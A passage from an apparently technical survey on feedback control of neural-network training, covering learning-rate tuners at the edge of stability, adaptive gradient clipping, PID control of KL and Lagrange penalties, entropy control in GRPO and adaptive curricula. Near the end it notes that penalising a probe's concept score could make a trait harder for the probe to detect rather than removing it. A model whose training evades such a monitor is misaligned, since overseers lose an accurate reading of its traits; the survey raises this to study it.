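Rescaling the weights in this way leaves the network's output unchanged but affects how it learns next, whereas permuting the hidden units affects neither. In the earlier example, the weights w = 2 and v = 3 give the same output as w = 6 and v = 1. For an input of 1, one small gradient step changes the output in proportion to w² + v², which is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second. The same training example therefore changes the output almost three times as much in the second network. Someone who compares only the current outputs would treat the two networks as identical and misjudge the effect of the next correction by that factor.

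w² + v² is also the entry of the neural tangent kernel for this input. Besides the current predictions or traits, a controller needs an estimate of how strongly training would move them. It can measure this gain by making a small change to the training and observing the response, which is the idea behind susceptibilities. Computing the full kernel is impractical for a large model. The kernel already has about 127,000 entries for 357 training houses, and a language model's would be far larger because the model has a separate output for every possible next piece of text at every position. But a controller for twenty traits and ten datasets needs only 200 gains, as long as it measures them again as training proceeds.

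In the teacher-student models, the overlaps and the output weights together form a state in the strict sense. Nobody has found such a short list of quantities for a large language model, and a few probe readings may not form a state even if they are accurate. Researchers could test a candidate list by training several copies of a model in different ways until their readings match, then training them all on the same data. If the readings diverge, the list leaves out something that matters for control.

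Even without such a list, researchers can use the small models to choose what kind of feedback rule to try. The exact schedule of Mori and colleagues requires random inputs and known teachers, but the rule to begin replay when two losses become equal worked on clothing images without either. Because that rule relies on losses measured during training, it does not require an accurate forecast of when they will become equal.

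## Learning-rate controllers and the curvature they disturb

The learning rate is the simplest actuator in a training run because it is one number that multiplies every update. Automatic tuners adjust it in a closed loop, choosing a rate at each step based on how the loss behaves near the current weights. But on many neural networks they do worse than a constant rate, because the rate they choose changes the curvature of the loss.

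### The stability limit

Take a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature λ. The loss is λx²/2, its gradient is λx, and a step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) x(t)

The distance to the minimum shrinks as long as 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means that the learning rate η must be below 2/λ. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.2. Starting from x = 1, where the loss is 5, a step with η = 0.19 lands at −0.9 and lowers the loss to 4.05. A step with η = 0.21 lands at −1.1 and raises it to 6.05, and ten such steps raise it to about 34. (This is the case of zero delay in the earlier table of limits.)

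The loss of a network with many weights curves by different amounts in different directions. The network's sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Since the same learning rate η applies in every direction, the sharpest direction limits how large η can be.

### Regulation without a controller

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of a real network tends to climb during full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole dataset. This tendency is called progressive sharpening. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sharpness then reaches about 2/η and oscillates around that value for a long part of the run, while the loss rises on some steps but keeps falling over longer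 periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

On a fixed parabola, training would diverge as soon as the sharpness passed 2/η. Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024), in *Stepping on the Edge*, explain why networks usually escape this, using a model by Damian and colleagues. It follows the sharpness λ and the displacement x along the sharpest direction:

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ(t)) x(t)

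λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(a − b x(t)²)

The constant a sets how fast ordinary learning raises the sharpness, and b sets how strongly a large displacement lowers it. While ηλ is below 2, x shrinks and the sharpness rises. Once ηλ exceeds 2, x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude until bx² exceeds a and the sharpness falls again. With η = 1, a = 0.03 and b = 0.3, the sharpness rises by 0.03 per step when x is near zero and falls whenever x² is above 0.1.

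The learning rate determines the set point of this feedback loop, which nobody designed. The sharpness settles near 200 at η = 0.01 and near 400 at η = 0.005. The origin of the constant a is less clear. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), researchers have proved explanations for the rise in sharpness only in simplified models. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves room for the increase.

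### Winning each step and losing the run

Roulet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, examined what happens to this loop when a tuner takes over the learning rate. They tested two classical designs. A line search tries a large rate and reduces it by 10 or 20% at a time until the step satisfies

f(w + ηu) ≤ f(w) + cη(u·g)

Here f is the loss, u the direction of the update, g the gradient and c a small constant such as 0.0001. Because u points downhill, u·g is negative, so the rule accepts only steps that lower the loss. The second design, the greedy tuner, fits a parabola to the loss along u and steps to its lowest point:

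η = −(u·g) / (uᵀHu)

H is the Hessian. On the parabola with one weight, this gives η = 1/λ and reaches the minimum in a single step.

The researchers compared both tuners with the best constant learning rate from a grid. They trained two image networks (a ResNet and an MLP Mixer) with gradient descent, and a vision transformer and a small character-level language model with RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Full-batch training and repeated measurements of sharpness take a lot of computation, so the datasets were small: 4,096 images from CIFAR-10, 1,024 from a subset of ImageNet, and 2,048 passages of 64 characters from Shakespeare. The tuners had been effective on a linear classifier, but both did worse than the constant rate on the four networks. The line search was sometimes ahead early in training.

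In a separate test on CIFAR-100 images, the greedy tuner's step lowered the loss more than a step twice as long from the same weights. This held throughout training, but training with the longer steps reached a lower final loss.

Sharpness measurements explain the reversal. Under the tuners, the learning rate fell by three orders of magnitude while the sharpness rose, and their product stayed just below 2. The gradient grew less than tenfold, so the steps became at least a hundred times shorter.

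The two-variable model reproduces this. If a tuner always sets η to 1.9/λ, each step multiplies x by −0.9. The oscillation dies out, and so does the only term that lowers the sharpness, which then rises by 1.9a/λ per step. With a = 1 and an initial learning rate of 1, the sharpness climbs from 1.9 to about 62 within 1,000 steps, and the learning rate drops to about 0.03. The tuner keeps ηλ at 1.9, but λ can still rise and η fall without limit. A constant learning rate prevents this drift because it gives the sharpness a fixed level to return to.

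The tuners fail because they suppress an oscillation that looks wasteful but keeps the curvature in check. They measure the loss directly and act on the same step, so the failure doesn't come from a poor sensor or a delay.

### Setting the rate at the edge

Roulet and colleagues then built a tuner that preserves the oscillation. Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning (CDAT) multiplies the greedy rate by a factor σ:

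η = σ · max(−u·g, 0) / |uᵀHu|

With σ = 1 this is the greedy tuner, and with σ = 2 it takes the longest step that the fitted parabola predicts will not raise the loss. On the parabola with λ = 10, that step goes from 1 to −1 and leaves the loss unchanged, so σ = 2 makes sense only for a loss whose curvature can change.

CDAT measures the curvature along the update, which mixes sharp and flat directions. Suppose a loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the weights are 0.1 from the minimum along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one. With σ = 2, CDAT sets the rate to 0.36, above the stability limit of 0.2 for the sharp direction. The distance from the minimum in that direction grows from 0.1 to 0.26, and the gradient now points mostly along it, so the next rate is only 0.21. The rule thus causes an oscillation and then lowers the rate towards the stability limit.

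In full-batch training, CDAT with σ = 2 matched or beat the tuned constant rate in most cases and always beat the greedy tuner. Setting σ to 2.0625 worked even better on all the networks except the MLP Mixer, while 2.5 generally led to divergence. CDAT did not improve on the constant rate for the language model trained with RMSProp. In a run with gradient descent, the sharpness fell slightly over time instead of rising. The learning rate also increased gradually at the start, much like the warm-up that engineers usually schedule by hand.

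Measuring the sharpness more exactly made the tuner worse. When the researchers set the learning rate η to σ/λ, where λ is the exact largest eigenvalue, σ = 2 performed poorly and σ = 3 performed well. The exact sharpness does not account for how closely the update aligns with the sharpest direction, so it is not quite the right quantity for the controller to use.

CDAT is less convincing as a practical tool. A preset schedule with warm-up and decay could outperform it even in full-batch training. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, note that tuning at the edge can beat a constant rate but not the usual schedules. On ImageNet, CDAT doubled the running time. The model behind it predicts runaway sharpening for any σ below 2 and divergence for any σ above 2, but in practice a range of values around 2 worked. Roulet and colleagues see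 CDAT as a diagnostic tool and suggest that better models would let researchers design tuners with methods from control theory, such as nonlinear state feedback.

### When the sensor sees only a sample

Roulet, Agarwala and Pedregosa, three of the same researchers, had already seen a line search drive up the sharpness. *On the Interplay Between Stepsize Tuning and Progressive Sharpening* (2023) compared the Armijo line search, which uses the rule above, with the Polyak step size on CIFAR-10. The Polyak step size divides the current loss by the squared length of the gradient and caps the result at 1. In full-batch training, the line search lowered the loss at every step but fell far behind a constant learning rate. The Polyak rule let the loss jump around, but it kept the sharpness low and did better than both.

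A calculation on a parabola explains only the first result. On a parabola, the line search accepts any rate up to 2(1 − c)/λ, which is just below the edge. Since it reduces the rate by 20% at a time, it can stop anywhere between 80 and 100% of that limit. Setting c to zero and reducing the rate in finer steps brought the line search closer to the edge and improved it considerably. The same calculation gives 1/(2λ) for the Polyak rule, a quarter of the rate at the edge, but in the experiments the rule ran at or above the edge, often at its cap of 1. The calculation assumes fixed curvature, so it cannot predict where the learning rate and the curvature will settle when both change.

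Most training uses small random batches, which change what a tuner measures. On a fully connected network with batches of 4,096 images, the line search behaved as it did in full-batch training. With 1,024 it trained well. With 256 it often chose the maximum rate of 1, stayed above the edge and did much worse than a constant rate, probably because a batch usually permits a longer step than the full dataset would. At a suitable batch size, this error cancels the line search's tendency to stay below the edge, so earlier successes of line searches on small batches may be partly luck.

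CDAT has the same weakness. Its best factor was lower for smaller batches, and at some batch sizes the greedy setting beat the edge setting. Averaging the measurements over several steps helped. With the Adam optimizer and small batches, CDAT generally matched or underperformed the tuned baselines. Random batches also weaken progressive sharpening, so such a controller has less to correct.

Later work has refined which curvature to measure. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness of the full loss does not always show whether training on small batches is stable. Curvature measured on the batches settles at 2/η for plain gradient descent. Momentum averages over earlier gradients, with β as their weight, and when batches are small it lowers this level to 2(1 − β)/η. For the common value β = 0.9, that is a tenth of the level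 without momentum. With large batches, momentum instead permits higher curvature than plain gradient descent does.

### Late gradients

In asynchronous training, many machines update shared weights without waiting for each other, so gradients arrive late, as they do in the pipelined training described earlier. *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Nacson and colleagues, 2019) obtains the same delay formula for the stability of a minimum. With a delay of 32 updates, the largest stable learning rate falls from 2/λ to about 0.048/λ, a factor of 41. If the learning rate stays the same, training can settle only in minima that are 41 times flatter, so delay affects which solution the network reaches as well as how fast it trains.

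They introduced delays into an image network that had settled after 10,000 epochs of training. The largest learning rate at which the network remained settled was inversely proportional to the delay, as in the earlier linear regression.

The correction also worked in ordinary training, though how well varied by network and dataset. With a delay of 32 and no adjustment, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to the delay raised this to 88.6%, compared with 90.4% for synchronous training with large batches. A VGG network reached only 61.4%, compared with 84.6% for synchronous training. Training for 30% more epochs closed both gaps. On ImageNet, the asynchronous network's error was 4.33 percentage points higher than the synchronous network's. Turning off momentum, which makes delayed training less stable, reduced the difference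 to 1.69 points.

### Sharpness in language models

Computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations, which long confined such measurements to small networks. Kalra and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation. They take the update that the optimizer is about to make and search for the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss, first by doubling or halving the rate and then by bisection. They define the critical sharpness as two divided by this rate. The search typically needs five or six evaluations of the loss, so a controller could use it during a large training run.

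They applied it to saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose through the rest of pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through the following stage. The learning rate was falling for most of this time, which raised the stability limit and allowed the sharpness to grow.

Cai and colleagues looked for the edge of stability in more than 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million weights. For each of over 3,000 saved copies, they replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation, compensated for directions of negative curvature, and simulated training at different learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at the actual rate but exploded at 1.2 times that rate, so the run was close to the edge. Runs were often close to the edge, but not with small batches or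 after large cuts in the learning rate. At very high rates, training went far beyond the edge and ended with a higher loss.

A sharpness controller therefore has something to regulate in some phases of a language-model run and very little in others. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that some researchers have used curvature control to keep large transformers away from the edge of stability altogether.

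### Clipping sudden spikes

Large runs also have loss spikes, sudden jumps that can ruin a model. *AdaGC* (2025) attributes them to combinations of unusual data, hardware faults, rounding errors and poor settings. Gradient clipping addresses the symptom, whatever the cause, by shortening any gradient longer than a threshold without changing its direction.

A fixed clipping threshold becomes too loose as gradients shrink over a run. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the threshold using a running mean and standard deviation of the gradient's length. When a gradient's length is z standard deviations above the mean, with z greater than 2.5, ZClip shortens it to 2.5²/z standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A gradient of length 0.9 would pass a fixed threshold of 1, but it is 14 standard deviations above the mean, so ZClip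 cuts it to about 0.22. The running averages use the shortened length, so a spike raises the next threshold only slightly. AdaGC works similarly but treats each weight matrix separately.

Kumar and colleagues trained a language model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens. At a peak learning rate of 0.001, they counted 12 spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed clipping threshold and none with ZClip. The table gives the training loss at several peak rates.

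| Peak learning rate | Fixed threshold | ZClip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |

At the lowest learning rate, training needed no correction. At 0.003, ZClip stabilized a run that otherwise failed, and it matched the best result of fixed clipping with 18.6 billion fewer tokens. At 0.005, the gradients stayed so large that both methods clipped constantly, and both runs diverged. ZClip compares each gradient with recent ones, so it can remove an outlier but cannot repair a run in which every gradient is too large.

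### People and AI agents at the controls

Engineers already intervene in large runs by hand, often by stopping the job, changing a setting and restarting. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents software that accepts such changes while training continues. A dashboard shows the loss and other measurements, and a command, such as one to change the learning rate, takes effect at the next available step.

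In their first test, a person adjusted the learning rate while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text, lowering it when the loss began to oscillate. This gave a lower final validation loss than a fixed schedule that decreased linearly from 0.00001 to zero. In the second test, the researchers deliberately set the rate to 0.005, 500 times the fixed schedule's starting rate, and gave the training log to OpenAI's o4-mini at every step. At each step, o4-mini could double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. It halved the rate repeatedly, and the run recovered. Getting from 0.005 to about 0.00001 would take nine halvings.

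Zhang and colleagues ran these demonstrations on one small model and report loss curves without repeated runs. They compared the AI agent with a run kept at the excessive learning rate, so the result shows that the agent can correct a gross error, which a simple rule might also do. Different operators may make different choices, so the software logs every command to let others replay the run.

*AI Training Manager* (2026) closes the feedback loop within a training run. A language model adjusts the job while it is running, and a separate program checks that each change stays within a permitted set of actions. *LLMZero* (2026) mostly closes the loop between runs. An agent studies the measurements from one run and proposes settings for the next, though it can also stop a poor run early.

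### What one number can select

The learning rate scales the entire update, so adjusting it cannot separate two things that a model learns from the same gradient. If a model is trained on arithmetic written in pirate speech, changing the rate affects how fast it learns both the arithmetic and the style, but does not make it learn the arithmetic without the style.

In a real network the separation is less strict, because the learning rate also affects the curvature and therefore the later gradients. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks. When it reached the edge of stability, they split the run in two and halved the learning rate in one copy, which took that copy off the edge for a while. The copy at the edge learned unusual and mislabelled images faster, while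 the other learned typical and borderline images faster.

An operator could not easily use this shift to choose a concept, because the learning rate triggered it but the data and the loss function determined which group gained. To gain, a group had to produce gradients that pointed consistently along the sharpest direction and did not fade. When the researchers moved the unusual images the same distance in random directions, the advantage largely disappeared. When they replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, only the mislabelled images still benefited.

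Changing the data gives more direct control. Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematics and general web text. High learning rates with little web text gave the best scores on mathematics problems but reduced the model's general knowledge. To improve mathematics while keeping general knowledge, they had to include web text, and a share of about 60% worked best at a learning rate of 0.00003.

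## Feedback control of penalty weights in reinforcement learning

Unlike the learning rate, which scales an entire update, a penalty weight scales only one part of the objective. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or actions, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty to limit things such as drift from the original model or contact with hazards. The weight on this penalty is an actuator, and researchers have adjusted it with the same kinds of controllers that run boilers and motors.

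### Holding a model near its starting point

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The reward came from a second model that predicted human preferences. A language model can exploit such a reward by drifting into odd text that scores well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

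R = r − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the predicted preference for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL and let β vary:

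e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β(t+1) = β(t) · (1 + 0.1 e)

If the KL is twice its target, the relative error is 1, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At this rate β doubles in about 35 updates. A KL at ten times its target would also raise β by 2%, because the limit cuts every relative error above 0.2 to 0.2.

The runs had about 1,950 batches for the style tasks and 3,900 for summaries. With one update per batch, β can double in 1 or 2% of a run, which is fast enough for gradual changes. But if β starts 100 times too small, it takes about 233 updates to recover, or 12% of a style run.

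### Proportional, integral and derivative control

The standard industrial controller, called PID, adds three responses to the error e, which is the measurement minus the target:

weight = K_P e(t) + K_I (e(1) + … + e(t)) + K_D (e(t) − e(t−1))

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the sum of all errors so far, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term.

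Suppose the KL is 1 above its target, and each unit of penalty weight beyond the level that balances the pull of the reward lowers it by 1 per update. Proportional control with K_P = 0.75 sets this extra weight to 0.75 times the error, which removes three quarters of the error at each update. If the reward then starts to push the KL up by an additional 0.3 per update, the error settles at 0.4, because balancing the push takes an extra weight of 0.3, which the controller maintains only while the error is 0.4.

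Integral control removes this leftover error because the summed error keeps growing until the error is zero, but it overshoots when used alone. The table follows the original example, without the extra push.

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, integral only (K_I = 0.25) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.97 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Error, with K_P = 0.75 added | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

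With integral control alone, the weight keeps rising as long as the error is positive, so it peaks just as the KL reaches its target. The high weight then pushes the KL far below the target, and in this example the swings never die out. The proportional term damps them because it shrinks as soon as the error does. A derivative term can act earlier, by raising the weight while the KL is still below its target but climbing, but it also amplifies noise, since the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either.

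Each update in Ziegler and colleagues' rule multiplies the existing β, so log β adds up the past errors. This makes the rule integral control of log β, although they call it a proportional controller in log space.

*Pixelis* (2026) puts a full PID expression inside the same kind of multiplication to hold the KL divergence of an 8-billion-parameter model between 0.10 and 0.20. There too, the term labelled proportional accumulates errors in log β, and the term labelled derivative provides the damping. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also uses a PID controller, because a fixed penalty weight leads to different KL divergences in models of different sizes. In one run of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the controller moved the penalty weight between 0.05 and 7.76, with a median of 0.13, to hold the KL divergence at 0.15.

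### Lagrange multipliers and windup

Penalty weights also arise when developers want the highest reward that keeps some cost J below a limit d. The classical method subtracts λJ from the reward, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. It trains the model to increase the result, and adjusts λ by gradient ascent:

λ(t+1) = max(0, λ(t) + K_I (J − d))

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this is integral control, because λ is a running sum of the violations. In their experiments, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the table above, where the weight peaks when the error crosses zero.

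The sum also causes a problem that control engineers call windup, which occurs when the policy (the model that chooses the actions) cannot respond for a while. Suppose the cost stays 10 above its limit for 100 updates because a robot has not yet learned to avoid obstacles. With K_I = 0.01, the multiplier rises by 10. If the robot then learns to keep the cost 5 below the limit, the multiplier takes 200 updates to come back down, and the robot is more cautious than necessary during that time.

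Windup also occurs when the actuator reaches its limit while the controller's sum of past errors keeps growing. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates from becoming too large, so the penalty's share of the total weight is λ/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 10 to 20 increases this share only from 91% to 95%, but the controller must later undo the entire increase in λ.

The usual remedy is to limit the sum. Stooke and colleagues keep it at or above zero, so that a long safe period does not offset later violations. *Pixelis* limits it to between −5 and 5. A controller that sets the difficulty of training tasks needs bounds for similar reasons.

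*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which an adaptive KL penalty may have corrected late. The reward began to fall midway through training because the model had moved far from the original and the penalty had come to dominate. A slow controller can cause this, but the penalty also grows with the KL when β is constant.

### Costs and constraints in practice

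Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards. The most complex robot, Doggo, has four legs and 12 joints. In a task with buttons, its cost oscillated under integral control (K_I = 0.01) at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations while keeping the reward high.

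On a harder navigation task with a cost limit of 50, they compared many values of the integral gain K_I, with four runs for each. Raising K_I also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the reward. In the button task, a K_I of 0.1 "slams the control to the extremes", leaving the robot less opportunity to learn from the reward. With proportional control added, the navigation cost was steady and the reward fairly high for K_I between roughly 0.0001 and 0.1. The derivative term, which responded only to rising costs, prevented overshoot in the button task.

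The right gains depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the penalty must be ten times larger to have the same influence, so the old gains are ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues compensated by scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Learning then followed almost the same course whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

*Saute RL* (2022) found less benefit, reporting no significant difference between PID and the ordinary multiplier after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, both earned an average reward of 2.91. The mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID, at 83 compared with 64.

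*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem outside reinforcement learning. It proves that applying ordinary momentum to the multiplier is equivalent to proportional-integral (PI) control with a negative proportional gain, so momentum removes damping when more is needed.

In one experiment, an image network was trained on CIFAR-10 with each constrained layer allowed to keep at most 30% of its weights. With gradient ascent on the multipliers, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below this limit, and the network reached 84.1% test accuracy. With PI control, they ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2%. Overshoot reduced accuracy here because it removed weights that the network was allowed to keep.

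A second experiment required a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate across demographic groups. The proportional term amplified the noise in the measurements and made the multipliers unstable. Averaging the error over many measurements solved this, and the controller then reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. Both methods reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%. Sohrabi and colleagues updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, which made the measurements exact but lengthened the delay in the loop.

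### Keeping a language model's entropy steady

Entropy measures how evenly a language model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, or pieces of text. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems tends to drive entropy towards zero, and the model then repeats a few solutions instead of finding others. GRPO, a common training method, compares the scores of several answers to the same problem. Reinforcing answers that score above average usually lowers entropy, and penalising those that score below average usually raises it.

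Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, use this difference as an actuator. With H as the current entropy, they compute

α = K_P (H − target) + K_I (sum of earlier values of H − target)

and multiply the weight of above-average answers by 1 + α and that of below-average answers by 1 − α. They change the weights only for tokens with a probability above 0.95. With their gains of 1 and 0.01 and a target of 0.1, an entropy of 0.05 produces a proportional correction of −0.05. If the shortfall lasts 100 steps, the integral term contributes another −0.05.

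Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control alone brings entropy to its target when training uses answers from the current model. But the proof assumes that entropy would stay at the target without correction, and in their ordinary GRPO run it fell steadily. In the KL example, a steady push like this left an error of 0.4 under proportional control. When the answers come from a slightly older copy of the model, the mismatch adds another push, and both theory and experiment show that the integral term is necessary. Average accuracy in that setting was 49.3% with GRPO, 52.2% with proportional control and 54.7% with both terms.

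The published code keeps α between −1 and 1 but does not limit the sum, so windup is possible. Windup is slow when entropy is below the target of 0.1, because entropy can be at most 0.1 too low. Even if entropy fell to zero, α would need about 900 steps to reach −1. The sum could wind up much faster if entropy were far above the target.

Two successors from 2026 replace the PI formula with an on-off rule, like a thermostat's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, discard above-average answers when entropy is below a target band and below-average answers when it is above. With a fixed target of 0.5, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. The actuator had saturated, because the model now solved most problems and too few wrong answers remained to raise entropy reliably. Gradually lowering the target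 band from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 kept training stable and sustained the improvement beyond 400,000 samples.

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) acts on rare tokens instead. When entropy is below 0.3, it gives 10% more weight to the most surprising tenth of the tokens in above-average answers. Otherwise it leaves GRPO unchanged. The method must act early, because rare tokens become rarer as entropy falls, so reweighting them has less effect.

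Their experiments directly compared open and closed loops. When they applied the extra weight at every step regardless of entropy, an increase of 1% slowed the collapse, 5% or more made entropy rise steadily, and 100% made training diverge. With the feedback rule, any increase between 5% and 50% kept entropy near the target, so they did not need to find the right weight in advance.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and Liu, 2026) uses another actuator, the thresholds at which the training method stops responding to changes in a token's probability.

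The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Source | Model | Run length | GRPO | With entropy control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 2,000 steps | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 100,000 problems | 47.2 | 53.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 5,000 steps | 49.1 | 54.4 |
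| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 14B | over 1,500 steps | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32B | over 1,500 steps | 56.1 | 60.7 |

The evidence that these controllers hold entropy near a target is stronger than the evidence for any particular gain in accuracy. When Li and colleagues ran EntroPIC on their own 4-billion-weight model, it averaged 46.6%, slightly below plain GRPO. They were testing a competitor's method on a different model and different data, but the result suggests that EntroPIC's advantage does not always carry over.

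### What a concept score would supply

These loops rely on a measurement that takes little compute, an input that moves it in a known direction, and a stated target. KL and entropy come from probabilities that the model computes anyway, and a simulator can count contacts with hazards. Sohrabi and colleagues explicitly assume that raising the multiplier lowers the violation. An appendix to *EntroPIC* describes α as rising when entropy falls, which contradicts the formula and the code. A controller built from that description would speed up the entropy collapse.

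A probe's concept score would provide a measurement that takes little compute. But a probe becomes outdated as the model changes, whereas the definition of KL stays the same throughout a run. Averaging the probe's readings cannot correct this.

Developers could also state a target, such as no more pirate speech than the model used before training. Choosing the target's value still takes experiments. When Yang and colleagues raised the entropy target from 0.1 to 0.3, average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.0%, but the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts rose from 72.5% to 75.5%. Li and colleagues had to change the target during the run.

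The direction of effect is the least certain. A heavier penalty on the probe's reading would probably lower the reading, but not necessarily the trait. An integral term would keep increasing the penalty until the reading reached its target, even if the reading fell only because training had made the trait harder for the probe to detect. A multiplier can still be useful alongside a probe, for example to balance corrections against retractions when the probe supplies the reward, but it cannot show whether the trait has changed.

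## A feedback-controlled curriculum for reinforcement learning

A penalty controller changes how much each part of the objective counts. But in reinforcement learning with GRPO, many training problems add nothing to the objective, because GRPO learns from a problem only when some answers score better than others. A curriculum determines which problems the model sees and when. If developers measure how often the model solves each kind of problem, they can use those solve rates as feedback to adjust the curriculum.

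### Why very easy and very hard problems teach little

Suppose a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass rate. The variance of the reward is then p(1 − p). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer. When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no gradient. For a group of G answers, this happens with probability

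pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Groups of 4 without a signal | Groups of 8 without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 81% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 81% | 66% |

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives the average size of the advantage as 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. This is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.05 or 0.95. The formula assumes large groups. In groups of four, the average at 0.05 is about a fifth of the average at 0.5, because most groups at the lower pass rate contain no correct answer.

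The waste is large. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had the language model Qwen3-1.7B attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training. On 51.4% of them, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Which problems are useful also changes during a run. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that on data of medium difficulty, the share of problems with a usable signal fell from about 60% to about 40% during GRPO training.

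### A schedule that responds to measured skill

The traditional curriculum goes from easy to hard on a fixed timetable, which is open-loop control. Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, added feedback to such a timetable and called the result ClosedLoopGaussian. Their task is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine two to five given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The count of numbers defines four difficulty levels, k = 0 to 3. At step t of 1,600, the sampler centres on the level

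x(t) = 3 · (t/1599)^β

and draws level k with a probability proportional to

exp(−(k − x)² / (2σ²)) + 0.01

A smaller pace β moves the centre towards hard problems sooner, and a larger spread σ gives the model more practice at neighbouring levels. In the fixed schedule, both stay at 0.5. Halfway through the run, the centre is at 2.12, so 75% of the problems have four numbers, 17% have five, 7% have three and 1% have two. The schedule uses this mix even if the model still fails most three-number problems.

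ClosedLoopGaussian tests the model every 100 steps on 100 held-out problems from each level. It compares the model's accuracy on each level with two thresholds, which Pant and colleagues based on typical results from the middle of training.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Upper threshold | Lower threshold | Weight for speeding up | Weight for slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 0.25 | 1 |
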